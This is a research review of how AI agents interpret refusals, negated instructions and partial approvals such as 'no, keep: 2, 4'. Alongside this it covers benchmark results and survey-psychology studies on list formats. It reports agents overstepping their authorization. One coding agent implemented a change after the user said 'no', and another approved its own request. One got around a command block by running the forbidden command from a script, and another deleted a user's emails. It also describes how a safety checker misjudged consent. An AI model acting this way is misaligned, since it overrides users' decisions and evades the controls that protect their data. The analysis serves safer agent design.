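| Llama 3 8B | open | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

Even these scores overstate the open models' ability. Some sets of rules have no consistent outcome, so the skeptical answer is "yes" only because no outcome contradicts it. A model that fails to detect the circularity in the rules also answers "yes". On 30 such sets, two of the open models got 23 and 25 right in the skeptical sense but only 3 and 2 in the credulous sense, where the right answer is "no". Reordering the rules also changed the open models' answers in more than half of the cases, compared with 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

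Bao and colleagues also ran the test without naming a sense. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then agreed with each other on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent outcome existed and every such outcome led to that answer. Otherwise, they replied that they couldn't determine it. This rule doesn't quite match any of the four senses, but it is a sensible way to handle an unclear question. It resembles the open reading of "no, keep: 2, 4", which leaves the other four files undecided. Two of the open models tended to give a definite yes or no even when the correct answer was "undetermined". Llama 3 8B did so 74% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 71%, though DeepSeek-R1 had often reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning before choosing the wrong option.

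The open models did better when the prompt told them to state the value of every item before answering. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on a separate set of 44 problems rose from 59% to 82%, and the other two models also improved.

These results suggest that a frontier model would apply the rule correctly if a developer told it that "not" covers only the next number, or that unlisted items remain undecided. But the test used artificial rules and only one level of difficulty for the frontier models. Users also don't state which sense of "no" they mean, and the test provides little evidence of how a model would work that out from a conversation.

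### Does "disagree" mean approval?

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter, who may be permanently disabled without it. The proposal was either "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same sentence with "should not". Eight small open models disagreed with the "should not" proposals 80% of the time. Elkins and Chun describe this as "effectively endorsing robbery despite explicit negation in the prompt".

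That conclusion looks much weaker when compared with the answers to the positive proposals. Elkins and Chun report how often the models agreed with these proposals, so the disagreement rate is 100% minus that figure.

| Proposal | Small open models disagreed | US commercial models disagreed | Chinese models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They should …" | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| "They should not …" | 80% | 40% | 27% |

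A model that answers consistently should disagree with one of the two proposals and agree with the other, so the two figures in a column should add up to about 100%. They add up to 96% for the Chinese models, 115% for the US models and about 150% for the small open models. The small open models often disagreed with both robbing the store and not robbing it, so their answers were inconsistent but didn't show a steady preference for robbery.

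At least three explanations fit, and in none of them does the model approve of robbing the store. The models may have missed the "not", in which case they would have disagreed with both proposals about 71% of the time, fairly close to the 80% that Elkins and Chun found. Elkins and Chun favour this explanation, but a model that reads "should not rob" as "should rob" and then disagrees is rejecting the robbery. The models may instead have tended to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal was. Or they may have used "disagree" to mean that they disapproved of robbery, which is a mistake about how to answer a negative sentence.

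The models' reasons would help settle this. A model that answers "disagree" and then explains that theft is wrong has misused the word. Elkins and Chun asked for a paragraph of reasoning with every answer, but their main analysis uses only the words "agree" and "disagree". The required format put the decision before the reasoning, so a model that didn't reason separately had to answer before it reasoned.

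In the most extreme result, the open models disagreed 97% of the time with proposals such as "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". Elkins and Chun again count this as endorsing the robbery, but someone could disagree simply because it sounds terrible not to save a child. The US models also disagreed with these proposals 61% of the time.

The gap between open and commercial models may have more to do with size or training than with openness. All eight models in the open group were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The Chinese group included DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, which are also open but far larger, and it was about as consistent as the US group. The commercial models also varied a lot. Elkins and Chun measured how far each model's apparent support for an action moved between wordings, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal.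 Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it.

Hasan and colleagues' results make it more plausible that models lean towards either "yes" or "no". They tested 29 models, most of them open, on simple inferences, such as whether Savir will probably be at a party, given that Savir "must be" there. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above 50%. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to almost everything, while Gemma 4 E2B and Granite 3.2 8B leaned heavily towards "no". The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could.

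Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing a negative question. Average accuracy across all models was 52% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% with "not correct" or "not valid". The strongest models had some of the largest drops. But "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" can also mean "Isn't it correct?", which invites a "yes" if Savir will be there. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity, though they count only the literal meaning as correct. The last column below shows how the models would have done if the scoring were reversed to fit the other meaning.

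| Model | Type | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same answers, if "not correct" means "isn't it correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 78% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 63% | 30% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 92% | 37% | 63% |

With the scoring reversed, the two Claude models do as well on "not correct" as on "incorrect". They seem to have reasoned equally well in both cases and taken the question in its conversational sense. If a test scores only the opening word, a model that reads the question this way gets the same score as one that doesn't understand "not".

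### The same judgment with a different "yes"

Huang, Lu and Cai (*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, 2026) compared the opening "yes" or "no" of a model's answer with the rest of the answer. They asked eight models in six languages about up to 105 short moral stories and collected 1.1 million replies. In some conditions, the model had to write a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". The researchers interpreted the opening word by a fixed rule that treated the question as positive, so "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" meant "wrong", and they had another model read the whole sentence.

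The two readings disagreed in 3% of replies after plain questions and in 31% after negative questions. Across the stories, the judgments in these sentences correlated at 0.94 with those the same models gave when they could answer freely, but at only 0.67 with those the fixed rule read from the sentences' opening words. So the models mostly kept their view of what Finn did and changed the word they used to introduce it.

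The models' use of "yes" also depended on small differences in wording. After "Don't you think …?", they almost always used "yes" to affirm the positive claim. After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", they did so in only 22% of usable replies, and in the rest "yes" came with a sentence such as "I do not agree". In the experiments on human speakers, people also answered such questions in both ways. Models from the same company differed when asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly used "yes" to affirm the positive claim, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly used it to confirm the negative one.

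This supports the doubts about the robbery result, although Elkins and Chun used "agree" and "disagree" instead of "yes" and "no". Huang and colleagues found that models leaned towards "no" after plain questions, in every combination of model and language. On average, a model was 22 percentage points less likely to call an act wrong when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right.

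Six of the eight models were closed, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but most of the eight answered with little or no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight, also judged the sentences. Native readers of four of the languages agreed with its judgments on 95.5% of a sample of 400 replies, so its double role probably made little difference.

The main limitation of this test for agents is that the models answered questions, while an agent asks them and has to interpret the user's answers. A model that writes "Yes, I do not agree" may not interpret a user's "yes" the same way. Human speakers and listeners also don't always agree on what such an answer means.

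### "Any food except the chips"

The closest test of excluding items from a set comes from robotics. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their simulated tasks included instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate", where the permitted choices were a hamburger and fries. They trained three existing models, GR00T, π0 and π0.5, on positive instructions, then tested them on both positive and negative ones.

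| Model | Success with positive instructions | Success with negated instructions | Success with negated instructions after training on them too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71% | 1% | 69% |
| π0 | 68% | 15% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 3% | 89% |

The robots most likely went for the item the instruction named because in their training a named item had always been the one to pick up. Random choice among the hamburger, the fries and the chips can't explain a success rate of 3%, since it would avoid the chips two times out of three. Clumsiness can't explain it either, since π0.5 handled the same objects well when the instruction was positive. An agent that made the same mistake of acting on the named items would respond to "don't delete 2 and 4" by deleting exactly those two files.

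The last column shows that the problem comes largely from training. Li and colleagues also developed a method that needs no new demonstrations with negated instructions, and it brought π0.5 to 88%. On a physical robot arm, it raised success on negated instructions from 12% to 89%.

They also had a small open model, Qwen3-VL 2B, rewrite each negated instruction as a positive one, so that "any food except the chips" might become "the hamburger". This raised π0.5 from 3% to 56% on negated instructions but lowered it from 93% to 72% on positive ones. An agent takes a similar step if it turns "everything except 2 and 4" into "delete 1, 3, 5, 6". A frontier model would probably make far fewer mistakes with a list of numbers, but none of these tests measured that.

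The robot's task is also easier than the agent's in that the robot only has to choose one permitted item, and its instruction is already to put something on the plate. An agent that reads "no, keep: 2, 4" first has to decide whether the user has asked it to delete anything, and then has to handle all six files correctly.

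## Agents that misread a refusal or stretched an approval

In March 2026, a coding agent planned a change to a program and asked its user, "Shall I implement it?" The user typed "no", and the agent went ahead anyway. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a language model edit code and run commands. The user published the exchange as *Shall i implement it?* (bretonium, 2026) and later added a link to the full session.

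The exchange drew more than 150 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A copy of the thread on frontpage quotes the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, which went roughly like this:

1. The user has answered "no" to "Shall I implement it?"
2. The "no" probably rejects the request for permission, so the user means "just do it, stop asking".
3. An automatic message reads "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build", which confirms this.
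4. The user therefore wants the change without any more questions.

The user's own explanation in the thread was simpler: they had decided that they didn't want the feature.

The model misread what "no" referred to. The user was answering a single question, whether to implement the plan, and said no. People who mean that the agent didn't need to ask normally say more, such as "no need to ask". The model seems to have doubted its reading at first, since it went back to reread the conversation, but the automatic message then removed that doubt.

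According to OpenCode's documentation, plan mode is for analysis without changes, while build mode makes all the tools available. Several commenters thought the switch from plan to build mode explained the mistake. The model received a notice of the switch along with the user's "no", and the notice seemed to call for action. The commenters weren't sure whether the user had switched modes by hand or OpenCode had done it automatically.

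The switch to build mode makes the mistake easier to understand, but it is poor evidence of what the user wanted. Build mode lets the agent edit files, but it doesn't determine which edits the agent should make. A refusal also matters more in build mode, because in plan mode the agent shouldn't change anything, whatever the user answers. If OpenCode switched modes by itself, the message was no evidence of the user's wishes.

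Other commenters blamed the user, arguing that someone who wants nothing done can just not reply, so any reply suggests that the agent should do something. That is a strange rule for an agent that has just asked a yes-or-no question, since people reply to questions because they were asked. But the model may still be under pressure to act, because it has to respond to every message and a bare "no" gives it nothing to work on.

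An agent that received "No, keep: 2, 4" together with a message about build mode could easily conclude that the user had approved the other four deletions, and it would have more reason to think so than the agent in March did.

One session can't show how often agents do this, and the reasoning a model writes down isn't always what led to its action. Other people in the thread described similar cases. One person's agent asked for permission, wrote "Yes, go ahead" itself and started work. These are anecdotes too, and most involve models that have since been replaced.

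### Should the software enforce the "no"?

The thread also started an argument about where a refusal should take effect. Some programmers said the software around the model should handle it. In their view, when an agent asks a yes-or-no question, a "no" should stop the software from writing any files, and the model should never interpret the answer.

Others replied that the software can't do this alone. The agent asked its question in ordinary text, so the software would need a language model again to recognize the question as a request for permission and the reply as a refusal. Users also want to say more than yes or no. They may want to ask why a step is necessary or request a different design.

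Software that blocked every action after a reply beginning with "no" would treat "No, keep: 2, 4" as a refusal of the whole list. All six files would be safe, but the software would also block the deletions requested by a user who typed "no, keep 2, 4 and delete the rest".

Still, software doesn't need to understand a "no" to enforce one. It can keep file changes locked until the user approves them through a separate control, so that any reply it can't interpret leaves the lock closed. In the March session, the lock was already open when the model read the answer. (Some interfaces go further and store a decision on each action as data.)

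Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now does more to prevent edits in plan mode than it used to. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined the mode, found that it was mostly a short prompt and that the file-editing tool stayed available, though he had assumed the tools became read-only. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and asking for a different mode in the chat has no effect. If the user has made it possible to skip permission checks altogether in a session, the model still has instructions not to edit during planning, but Claude Code doesn't block its edits.

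An agent can also get around a block on particular commands. One commenter had set Claude Code to reject certain commands and reported that it wrote a forbidden command into a script and ran the script.

### How often agents exceed their authorization

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things the user hasn't authorized. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a test with 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would go beyond the instruction. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The agent has overstepped even though the user loses nothing important.

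The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment didn't block the unauthorized actions, and every task had a permitted way to finish. Another model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%.

| Model | Overstepped, low reasoning effort | Overstepped, high reasoning effort | Asked the user before finishing | Overstepped when it asked | Overstepped when it didn't ask |
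|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% | 2% | 21% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 32% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, partly because it led GPT-5.6 Sol to overstep less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often. In the March transcript, the model used its reasoning to explain away a plain refusal, which suggests one way that reasoning can hurt.

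In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when they faced only ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an inconvenient rule (23.5% of runs), than when the environment contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). One of these ordinary pressures is a phrase with two plausible readings, only one of which the user meant. This is the closest case in the test to "no, keep: 2, 4", but Zhang and colleagues give no separate rate for it.

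The limits of an authorization can also be unclear. A person checked the automatic grading of 100 runs and disagreed with three of the verdicts on whether the agent had overstepped. In one, the user had asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent added the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought these details went beyond the request, but the grading model had classed them as acceptable context.

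*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a different test. Each of its 648 tasks offered a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authorization, such as searching a manager's mailbox for details to add to an email. The more capable of the 13 models tested took such shortcuts in 43 to 61% of runs. The researchers kept only tasks in which trial models had taken a shortcut at least twice in eight attempts, so these figures don't estimate rates in normal use. But the shortcuts were rarely necessary. In 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping.

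Less capable models overstepped less often, partly because they got less done. Llama 4 Maverick completed the task in 27% of runs and overstepped in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed it in 92% and overstepped in 57%. More capable models may interpret a short reply better, but these results give no reason to assume they will also be more careful about what it permits.

### Does asking the user help?

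In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This is only a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent may ask because it has noticed that an action could be off limits, and noticing this may keep it within bounds. Some tasks may also prompt more questions and be easier to complete properly.

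The association between asking and overstepping remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. Differences between tasks in the same subject area could still explain it. The size of the gap varied a lot between models. With low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped at nearly the same rate whether it asked (15.3% of runs) or didn't (16.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash had by far the largest gap, but it asked in only 143 of its 1,716 runs.

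Many of the questions also came too late. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user something at some point. In 214 of these (68%), it asked only after it had first overstepped, so the question couldn't have prevented that. (These late questions may make asking look less useful than it is, because most of them count towards the 14.0%.)

The simulated user's replies were also unusually easy to interpret. When an agent proposed several things in one message, the simulated user had instructions to consider each part separately, approve what was within the authorization, explicitly refuse what wasn't, and make sure that approving one part never implied consent to another.

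Real people don't follow such instructions. A user who types "no, keep: 2, 4" has clearly addressed only two parts of a six-part proposal. Asking helps only if the agent understands the answer, and the agent in the March transcript asked first and still overstepped. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

### Approvals that don't cover the action

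Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and the repeated requests led them to stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model checks the riskier actions instead of the user. This model is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

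Anthropic designed auto mode partly in response to incidents inside the company. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

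An agent could make mistakes similar to both of these in the six-file case. In the first, the agent had to decide how many things the instruction covered, which is like deciding whether "no" applies to the rest of the files. In the second, it had to decide what a short label referred to, which is like deciding which item "2" means when there are two numbered lists.

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

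In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker accepted this as consent for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the checker treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

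### What this implies for the other four files

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a folder, approves a few deletions and then answers the next batch with "no, keep: 2, 4". The user hasn't said yes to deleting files 1, 3, 5 and 6, but did ask for a clear-out, has approved similar deletions and hasn't objected to these four. The agent has to decide whether the earlier approval covers these files. In the misses Anthropic examined, its checker got this judgment wrong most often.

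The exception reading may still be what the user meant. Anthropic's test contained dangerous actions that agents had attempted, not short replies to a batch of proposals, so it can't show how often that reading would be wrong. It does show that a model can clearly recognize that an action is dangerous and still wrongly conclude that the user approved it. An agent that acts on the exception reading therefore shouldn't rely on a second model to catch the error if that reading is wrong.

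The checker would also be missing the list that the user was answering. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages to keep the agent from persuading the checker, which sees mainly what the user wrote and which commands the agent wants to run. If the agent wrote its list of six files as ordinary text, the checker would see "no, keep: 2, 4" followed by commands to delete four files by name. It couldn't match the numbers to the names, so it couldn't even tell whether the agent was keeping the right two files.

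The checker might well stop the deletions anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session unless it finds authorization. For some other deletions, the user can lift the block by naming the exact target. In its usual sense, "Keep: 2, 4" names the files the agent should leave alone, not the ones to delete.

A high overall approval rate is little evidence that a user who has just typed "no" approves the remaining actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, higher than the earlier figure of 93%, but that average covers all requests, most of which are probably routine.

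Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. A list of six proposed deletions resembles a plan at least as much as a single request, so a high approval rate isn't a safe assumption. Anthropic takes the 39% as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

A quick approval doesn't prove that the user read the request, either. In the same article, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

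The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The result is still a reason to be wary of treating silence as approval. If people often approve a dangerous command right in front of them, their silence about four files in a longer list is weak evidence that they checked those files. A user who types "no, keep: 2, 4" is probably more attentive than someone who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time, but may still not have looked inside the other four files.

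### When the agent loses the instruction

An agent can also understand a limit and later lose the instruction that set it. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted emails from its user's inbox although the user had told it to check before acting. The instruction was lost when the software shortened a long conversation to fit what the model could process at once. The user's wording was clear and the agent never asked about the deletions, so it did not misread a reply.

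Claude Code can lose instructions in a similar way. If a user writes "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the checker blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The checker rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens the conversation. To guarantee the limit, the user has to add a rule to the settings.

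The same could happen to "no, keep: 2, 4" even if the agent interprets it correctly at first. If the software drops the reply during a long job but keeps the original list of six deletions, files 2 and 4 will be listed for deletion again.

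## How the form of the question changes what people select

A user who has to sort six files can list the ones to keep or the ones to delete. If the user has decided about every file, both lists give the same result. Experiments on shortlisting suggest that people are often unsure about some items and leave those items off whichever list they are making.

### Choosing what to keep and choosing what to remove

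Psychologists call naming the options to keep *inclusion*, and crossing out the unwanted ones *elimination* or *exclusion*. *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (Yaniv and Schul, 1997) compared these procedures in two studies where people picked likely answers to a question from a set of alternatives. People who eliminated answers kept significantly larger sets, and their sets were also more accurate.

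A larger set is more likely to contain the right answer, so the gain in accuracy doesn't have to mean that elimination makes people think harder. Heller, Levin and Goransson (2002, *Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options*) also found larger sets under exclusion in three experiments, but no difference in the quality of the decisions once they corrected for set size.

Yaniv and Schul explain the larger sets with two cut-offs. A person includes an option only if it is above a high cut-off, and eliminates one only if it is below a lower cut-off. Options between the two are not marked under either procedure, so they are left out under inclusion and stay in under elimination.

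In the six-file example, suppose the user names a file to keep only if they put the chance of needing it at 70% or more, and names a file to delete only if they put that chance below 30%. The percentages in the table are made up.

| File | Chance that the user needs it | Agent asks "Which should I keep?" | Agent asks "Which should I delete?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | not named, deleted | not named, kept |
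| 2 | 95% | named, kept | not named, kept |
| 3 | 10% | not named, deleted | named, deleted |
| 4 | 90% | named, kept | not named, kept |
| 5 | 40% | not named, deleted | not named, kept |
| 6 | 20% | not named, deleted | named, deleted |

The user answers "2, 4" when asked which files to keep and "3, 6" when asked which to delete. If the agent treats both lists as complete, it deletes files 1, 3, 5 and 6 in the first case but only 3 and 6 in the second, although the user's opinion of the files is the same. The difference is files 1 and 5, which the user didn't mention in either answer.

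Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, tested this prediction with realistic career decisions and confirmed that the gap between the procedures was largest for the middling options. They suggest that each procedure implies a different status quo, so that people leave an option out under inclusion unless they have a reason to add it, and keep it under elimination unless they have a reason to remove it.

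In *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making*, Levin, Jasper and Forbes (1998) found the same gap when people narrowed down 24 cars or 32 graduate schools to a final choice in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, people who excluded options had more left than people who chose which to keep, whether or not the descriptions were missing information. The final choices did not differ systematically. That is reassuring for someone who needs only one car, but less so for someone clearing out a folder, because a file dropped in the first round is already gone.

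The effect may be small. Jasper and Ansted (2008), in *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice*, asked 76 students to decide which of 16 patients a hospital should seriously consider for an organ transplant. Students who crossed patients out kept 8.40 on average, and those who circled patients kept 8.15. Only the more liberal students showed the expected pattern of keeping more patients when crossing out (9.17 against 7.71), while the more conservative ones leaned the other way (7.63 against 8.59). The students chose their own procedure, so the study provides weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns one.

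The user with six files chose to write "keep" without being told to, so it also matters which procedure people choose. In *Prescreening of choice options in 'positive' and 'negative' decision-making tasks* (Levin, Prosansky and colleagues, 2001), participants screened the same descriptions of workers either to hire someone or to fire someone. When participants could choose the procedure, 81% of those who were hiring used inclusion and 61% of those who were firing used exclusion, according to Jasper and Ansted. With stocks, however, at least 70% used inclusion, whether they were adding to a portfolio or selling from it. So an agent that proposes deletions can't predict whether the user will name the files to delete or the ones to keep.

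In the firing task, "inclusion" meant listing the workers who might lose their jobs, so anyone the participant was unsure about stayed off the list and was safe. An uncertain item is safest when nothing happens to it unless the user names it. Files therefore have more protection when an agent asks "Which should I delete?" than when it asks "Which should I keep?"

The two cut-offs describe options that people have looked at and can't decide about. Items the user never considered also go unnamed, because the user has no opinion on them. If the agent reads "keep: 2, 4" as a complete list, it deletes the files the user was unsure about and the ones they never noticed, along with the ones they wanted gone. The linguistic case for treating a positive list as complete assumes that the speaker has a view on everything left out, and that assumption looks weakest for the files the user was unsure about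 or never noticed.

### "Do these" and "do anything but this"

A user who wants to delete four of six files can word the instruction positively, as in "delete 1, 3, 5, 6", or negatively, as in "delete everything except 2 and 4". A reader who misses one number in the positive version gets one file wrong, but a reader who misses the "except" and deletes only 2 and 4 gets all six wrong.

Recent experiments have tested a simpler case, with one forbidden action instead of a list of exceptions. The first experiment in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (2026) analyzed data from 30 people who learned rules linking German nouns to three keys. If a noun first appeared in green, its position on the screen showed which key to press when it came back. If it first appeared in red, they had to press either of the other two keys. Each of the 36 rounds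 had six new nouns, four of which came back four times each.

Participants responded more slowly to the red nouns, and the researchers found no sign that the gap shrank with repetition, even though participants changed how they chose keys. At first they often switched between the two permitted keys, but they increasingly stuck to one, which suggests that they were turning "not the middle key" into something like "the left key".

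This experiment can't show whether negative rules cause more errors. Participants were more accurate with the red nouns, but someone pressing keys at random would get 67% of those right and 33% of the green ones.

In *Can We Prepare to Negate?*, Dudschig and Kaup (2020) found that people made more mistakes after reading instructions such as "not left", often pressing the key that the instruction ruled out. This is a milder form of the robots' error of going for the one food they were supposed to avoid. The extra mistakes didn't appear when Dudschig and Kaup used pictures instead of words, so the wording seems to be part of the problem.

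Practice with negation helps only a little. In *How Not to Fall for the White Bear*, Wirth, Kunde and Pfister (2019) tracked people's finger movements in two experiments and found that negation impaired performance throughout. The impairment shrank when people had just dealt with another negation, especially if negations were frequent. In *Negation Processing in Children with ADHD*, a pilot study, Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues (2021) found long delays after "not left" and "not right", and they advise avoiding negation in instructions where possible.

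The delays hardly matter to someone typing a reply, who has much longer than the two seconds participants had for each noun. The errors are more worrying, because users often skim. A form that says "Tick the files you do not want to delete" requires the kind of conversion that people find hard, and someone who misses the "not" will tick the wrong files.

### A list of boxes or a question for each item

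An agent can replace the typed list with six boxes to tick or a yes-or-no question about each file. Survey researchers have compared these two formats for decades, since they need to know whether "select all that apply" gives the same answers as separate questions.

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons from three surveys of Washington State University students, each with more than 1,000 completed responses. The questions had 9 to 15 options each and asked, for example, which sports teams the students supported and where they ate on campus. Students picked more options in the yes-or-no format than in the check-all format in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. In the web surveys, the yes-or-no format also took them two and a half times as long on average.

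Extra clicks account for some of that time, but probably not all of it. Among students who got the list of boxes, those who took longer than average ticked 5.6 options and the rest ticked 3.7. The quicker students also favored options near the top of the list, which suggests that many ticked a few that fitted and moved on.

Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, repeated the comparison for the Pew Research Center. They randomly assigned 4,581 US adults to one of the formats and asked about 12 bad experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. More people reported each experience in the yes-or-no format, by 8 percentage points on average. Pew now uses separate questions in its online surveys whenever it can. Thomas and Klein, in *Merely Incidental?*, found a difference in the same direction in five web experiments, regardless of topic or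 country.

Not every comparison shows a clear gap. In *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, Lewis and Sauro asked people which well-known shopping websites they had used. One survey of 201 people compared a list of checkboxes with a grid of yes-or-no answers, and another of 260 people compared the checkboxes with a series of separate questions. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the polling company YouGov found large gaps in 2023 when it asked Americans which of 12 drinks they had ever tried.

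| Question | Select all that apply | Yes or no for each |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues: options chosen per question | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Lau and Kennedy: overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% |
| Lau and Kennedy: self or family lost a job and struggled to find another | 51% | 63% |
| YouGov: has tried wine | 74% | 84% |
| YouGov: has tried water | 93% | 99% |
| Lewis and Sauro: websites used, answers in a grid | 54.1% | 54.1% |
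| Lewis and Sauro: websites used, separate questions | 55.4% | 58.5% |

Lewis and Sauro suspect that a grid behaves much like a list of boxes and that only separate questions make a real difference. The student surveys are evidence against this. Each question was on one page and had 12.5 options on average, so 0.9 more choices per question is a gap of about 7 percentage points, close to Pew's. Perhaps Lewis and Sauro's lists were easy to answer correctly because they had only four or six familiar names. But Pew's lists had only six items each, so length alone can't explain the difference.

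In Lewis and Sauro's two surveys, 72% and 62% of respondents preferred checkboxes, while 13% and 17% preferred the yes-or-no format. An agent that requires an answer for each of 60 files will annoy its users, even if the answers are more accurate. Users may also stop reading the questions, as the 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code suggests.

### What an empty box means

Smyth and colleagues give three reasons why someone might leave a box empty: the option doesn't apply, the person is neutral or undecided, or they overlooked it. The researcher can't tell from the empty box which reason it was. How an agent treats an empty box depends on the label.

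| Why the user left the box for file 3 empty | Box says "Keep" | Box says "Delete" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is no | deleted, as the user wanted | kept, as the user wanted |
| The user isn't sure | deleted without a decision | kept without a decision |
| The user didn't consider the file | deleted unseen | kept unseen |

People leave out even obvious items when ticking a list. When YouGov asked people whether they had tried water, 7% of those who saw it in a list left it unticked, while 1% of those asked about it separately didn't say "yes". Among adults under 30, the figures were 16% and 4%. If users missed "Keep" boxes at the same 7% rate, independently for each file, someone who wanted to save two files would lose at least one about 14% of the time. People taking a survey have little to lose by rushing, so users with their own files at stake should do better.

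If each file has its own yes-or-no question, a blank can only mean that the user hasn't answered, so the agent has to ask again. Some students still treated yes-or-no questions as boxes to tick, marking only "yes" and leaving the rest blank. On average 2.7% did this, and on one question 11.3% did.

### Do separate questions inflate agreement?

The higher yes-or-no figures could also be inflated, because people tend to agree with whatever a question puts to them, a habit that survey researchers call *acquiescence*. If undecided people say "yes" because "no" feels disagreeable, the lower figures from the boxes may be closer to the truth. Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994), in *Do Respondents Really “Mark All That Apply” on Self-Administered Questions?*, found the same gap among high school students but could not rule out acquiescence, because they had no independent record of the right answers.

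Smyth and colleagues tested for acquiescence by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of their questions. If undecided students had been saying "yes" to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from "yes". It didn't for either question, and in the one about sports teams it drew mostly from "no".

That answers one objection but raises a problem for agents. Some of those students had apparently said "no" when they were really neutral, so a forced "no" doesn't always express a decision. Even when an agent asks about each file separately, whether a hesitant answer does harm depends on the wording. An undecided user who says "no" keeps the file if the question was "Delete file 3?" but deletes it if the question was "Keep file 3?"

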